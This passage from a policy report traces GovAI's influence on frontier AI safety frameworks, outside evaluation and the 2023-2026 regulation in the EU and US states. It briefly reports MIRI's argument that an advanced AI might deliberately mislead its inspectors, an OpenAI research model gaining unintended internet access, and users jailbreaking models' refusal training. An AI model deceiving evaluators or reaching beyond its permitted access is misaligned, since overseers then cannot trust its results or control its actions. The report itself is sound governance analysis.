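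These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a vague document. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 version of its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more topics, including current harms and information sharing. Anthropic again came first, but Google DeepMind was in the top three, well above its position in SaferAI's ranking.

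GovAI's influence is clearer in the evaluation than in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues write that many of their criteria include practices that won broad support in the 2023 survey, and they present their work as filling a gap left by proposals such as the grading rubric.

A high score might not be enough. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the labs' plans fall short of what mature industries expect, even though those industries have an easier task. An advanced AI system might deliberately mislead its inspectors, which an aircraft can't do.

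### Evaluators inside the companies

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) returns to the 2022 goal of expert scrutiny without leaks. It lists six requirements for effective scrutiny, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

In late 2026 two companies tried to give outside experts internal access while protecting confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of employees, according to its "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information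 and ask for delays, according to "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

Measured against ASPIRE, this is a large advance in access and a smaller one in independence, because each company still chooses who gets access and on what terms. It also goes well beyond the least ambitious review that Homewood and colleagues described. This evidence alone doesn't justify giving GovAI much credit, because METR had evaluated models from both companies by 2023 and the practice could have grown out of that relationship.

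OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It described these changes in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training of its most capable models for eleven days. The changes closely match what GovAI's researchers recommended two years earlier, but the incident may have influenced OpenAI more than any paper did.

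### The problem of competition

All these measures take time or money, and a company that adopts them voluntarily can drop them when a rival gets ahead. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google reportedly decided to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. SaferAI's researchers found that OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's policy they assessed both allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

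*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI policy brief, concludes that such clauses could raise total risk and should not count as best practice without much more scrutiny. The rationale for them is that if criminals can already get help from a rival's model, one company's strict safeguards may protect nobody and merely lose it customers. But a company can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how weak its safeguards are, so it may lower its own safeguards by mistake. The rationale also fails for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever competitors do. Standards could collapse quickly if one company's lapse led others to follow, or slip so gradually that nobody noticed.

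Schuett never expected voluntary measures to be enough. He wrote in 2023 that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that regulation would eventually be necessary. In the survey paper, he and his colleagues wrote that they hoped companies would experiment, best practices would emerge, standards bodies would write them down, and legislators would turn the standards into law. On this view, a voluntary measure is useful even if some companies later abandon it, because legislators can see that it is feasible.

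This has begun to happen. California, for example, can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

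## AI regulation and advice to governments

To hold companies to their safety promises, a law must specify which companies it covers and what they must do. Anderljung raised both points in 2022 and also asked how regulators could become more expert and adaptive. In July 2023, he and 23 co-authors offered answers in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that governments should regulate frontier models directly, regardless of what people used them for. Its definition included highly capable models that might be dangerous, even if the danger was unproven, because many of the proposed checks would take place before anyone knew what a model could do. The definition excluded narrow systems, even deadly ones, because their developers know what they do. A chemist who trains a program to find the most toxic molecules, for example, could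 be covered by more targeted laws.

### Why not just regulate uses?

Many existing and proposed AI rules dealt with particular uses, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. This approach works if officials can tell in advance who will use a system and for what. Anderljung and colleagues saw three problems with relying on it for frontier models.

Developers don't fully know what a model can do when they release it. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute, but specific skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real. But users also discover new abilities after release. They found, for example, that a model solves problems much better when told to think step by step.

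Even a developer that knows about a dangerous ability can't reliably keep people from using it. Users find prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Whether a use is harmful can also depend on facts the developer never sees, since the skill that helps a company write its newsletter also helps a propagandist.

Training one of the best AI models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished copy is much cheaper, so far more people can misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Rules for hospitals or power stations don't stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to begin while a model was still in development.

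### Standards, visibility and licences

Their proposal had three parts. Experts from industry, universities and consumer groups would develop safety standards. Registration, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection would give governments "visibility", meaning enough information to know what developers are doing. Some mechanism would make developers comply with the standards.

The mildest such mechanism is voluntary certification. A regulator might instead name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option is a licence, which a developer would need before widely releasing a frontier model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. Governments might also require a licence to develop the model, because thieves could steal it or the company may use it internally before release. There are precedents in the United States, where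 people need a special certificate to test experimental aircraft and most of those who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. They didn't recommend licensing the models of 2023. They also warned that governments acting too early could lock in bad rules, and that regulators without enough expertise would end up depending on the companies.

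Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess each model for dangerous abilities and let outside experts examine it. The developer would use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and would keep checking it afterwards, perhaps every three months. In the paper's examples, a chatbot with school-level knowledge of biology would face no special limits. An assistant that could help invent vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be offered only to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If an assistant could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

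### Who would hold the power?

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, saw the paper before it came out. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI had agreed to let him look for its weaknesses. He published his conclusions the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023).

Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A government that insists on a guarantee will push companies to withhold the full model and offer the public a restricted version. A few people inside those companies would then have far more power than everyone else. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of regulation fear, he argued, rivals will do anything to get the full model, including stealing it, while the people who could help defend society have only the restricted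 one. A licensing board would decide who may compete, so companies would have a strong incentive to try to control it. Because people can link home computers over the internet to train a model, thorough enforcement would require monitoring personal computers.

He preferred to regulate risky uses, hold wrongdoers liable, and make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted to keep powerful models open, so that defenders could use them too.

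A model can cause harm before its release, which weakens Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. A thief can steal the model, or it can cause trouble inside the company, as OpenAI found when its research model gained internet access. Liability is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because a court can't undo the harm.

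Howard's point about power is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues listed centralisation, capture by industry and abuse by governments among the risks of their own proposal. To counter centralisation, they suggested powers against abuse of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. These measures don't answer Howard's objection, which is about access to the most powerful systems. They also regarded open-source AI as a public good and wanted to hold back only potentially dangerous models until safe release was feasible. How close this brings them to Howard's position depends on who decides that a model is dangerous.

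Howard also complained that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations that took money from those companies' investors. The author list confirms the first part. Eight of the 24 gave an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, including three of the six lead authors. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. These people were proposing rules for their own employers, but those employers could still benefit, because a licence requirement that is only a nuisance to OpenAI could keep a small rival out altogether.

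The paper's suggested protections include subsidies for smaller developers, a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before governments act. These would help a future regulator stay independent, but they don't address the paper's own independence. Still, the group wasn't a lobby with a single view. Shavit helped Howard strengthen his critique, and Sara Hooker, another author, became the best-known critic of compute thresholds a year later.

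### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote that the question was now how governments would regulate frontier AI, not whether they would. None of the five authors listed an AI company as an affiliation. They examined how specific the law should be. For example, a legislature can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, or it can tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know what the limit requires, and the police can check it with a camera. A duty to drive reasonably also covers fog and ice, but drivers and police may disagree about what it means.

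The duty to test a model before release shows the same trade-off. It could be written as a principle that developers must use adequate methods to test their systems. It could also be written as a rule, which might, with invented numbers, require 20 biologists to spend 40 hours each with the model, following a set protocol, and bar its release if more than two of them complete a dangerous task. A company could follow the rule and learn little, for instance if the protocol left out tools that real users would have. Volkswagen famously gamed a rule by building diesel cars to do well in emissions tests but not on the road. Under the principle, the company has to look for a good method, but a regulator then has to judge whether it found one.

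Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improved. Testing for dangerous abilities was still "more art than science", and a developer's own staff were usually best at drawing out what its model could do. The recommendation was conditional on regulators and independent experts closely watching how companies applied the principles, and on governments urgently building up their own expertise.

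Those conditions matter a great deal because, by the paper's reasoning, vague duties suit companies whose interests match the public's, and it assumes that AI companies' interests don't. Without competent oversight, companies would in effect decide for themselves what counts as safe. Howard had quoted a warning about this from Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. She imagined a bank's chief executive telling Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

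Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators are better at judging a company's safety measures than at writing detailed measures for every company. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a plan is easier than writing the plan. But a regulator that can't run its own tests has to rely on what the company tells it.

### The law at the end of 2026

The EU and three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The table compares them with the three building blocks of 2023.

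| Law | In force | Standards | Visibility | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Duties in the Act, with details in a voluntary Code of Practice | Reports of serious incidents to the EU AI Office | Fines |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Each large developer writes and publishes its own framework | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Civil penalties |
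| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks; a state office can make further rules | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Published safety practices | Incident reports; confidential channels for whistleblowers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

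None of the four requires a developer to get a government licence before training or releasing a frontier model, so the part of the 2023 paper that most alarmed Howard has not become law. Visibility has been the most successful block. Standards are the weakest block in the American laws because companies largely write their own.

The EU's approach is the closest to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail, including a safety framework and, in many cases, outside evaluation. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it gives them a straightforward way to show they meet their duties.

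California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then set up a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A draft of the state's later law, SB 53, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date the committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Illinois later became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

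Some sceptics have come to support laws that mainly require disclosure. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, supports SB 53. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that early rules are hard to undo and may cause the outcomes they are meant to avoid. He would also rather regulate companies than models above a compute threshold. The American laws already partly do this, since their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

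New York's experience shows the drawback of broad duties. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed them "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is the closest of the three states' arrangements to the adaptive regulator that Anderljung had asked about, if the office can hire people who understand the technology.

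Britain has prioritised building expertise over passing legislation. In 2023 the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. In July 2024 a new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

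Rules on how AI is used, which Howard preferred, have also been delayed. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### How GovAI reached officials

GovAI's researchers were advising officials before the Policy Team existed. In spring 2022 Anderljung and Schuett worked on AI regulation for a few months while on loan to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, a British government office that looked for rules to change after the country left the EU. Between May and August GovAI responded to three official consultations, on an American framework for managing AI risk, the US research resource and Britain's computing needs. When a reader asked how the team would keep up with finance, data protection, competition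 and all the other fields that AI regulation affects, Anderljung admitted that the team would struggle.

GovAI made more secondments to the British government in 2023 and advised on the AI Safety Summit. Anderljung later became a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, a position GovAI describes as a drafting role. He served in the group on companies' internal risk management and governance, which Schaake chaired. GovAI did less in the United States until 2025. By August of that year, its staff list included a coordinator for a fellowship in Washington.

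This was more direct involvement than GovAI had planned in 2022, when it expected to leave most advocacy to others. It even advertised for a manager to "facilitate our policy engagement" (*Policy Team Project Manager*). GovAI kept closer to its plan when it came to campaigns over particular bills. The California Legislature's analysis of one such bill, *SB 53*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, but not GovAI.

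### What this says about influence

There is good evidence that GovAI had access to officials, though most of the detail comes from GovAI itself. It is less clear what officials did with the advice. After the 2022 secondment, the British government proposed to leave AI to its existing regulators, each in its own field. A year later, Anderljung proposed nearly the opposite, which was to regulate models directly. Either he and Schuett gave different advice in 2022 or ministers didn't follow their advice.

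Citations and borrowed terms are weaker evidence of influence than access to government. In a January 2024 Lawfare article, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek said that their 2023 paper had introduced the term "frontier" AI models, which now appears in state laws. But the term was already in use, including in a May 2023 paper on model evaluation that Anderljung also co-wrote, and legislators can adopt a term without adopting the policy associated with it.

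The most specific match between GovAI's work and an official decision is the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the July 2023 paper gave as an example of a simple threshold three months before the American executive order used it. But 10²⁶ is a round number that was probably just above the largest training run at the time, so officials could have arrived at it independently. AI companies whose staff had helped write the paper were also talking to the White House that year.

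The Code of Practice is the strongest case for GovAI's influence, because Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, helped draft it. But legislators had already settled the main duties, and he shared the work with other chairs and vice-chairs, while hundreds of outside participants sent comments. The case is weaker for the state laws. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used much the same template. Their laws may therefore owe more to California's example than to any think tank.

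If GovAI has influence, its funding matters. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Bordelon that the network drew attention away from present harms such as bias, and that licensing could protect leading companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, denied that the fellows were there to promote a funder's agenda.

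GovAI's 2023 paper supports part of the defence, since it called for urgent action on the risks of current systems and presented frontier regulation as an addition to that work. But a funder can shape a debate without giving instructions. If one foundation pays for much of the research on a subject, an official who consults several institutes may hear similar priorities from all of them.
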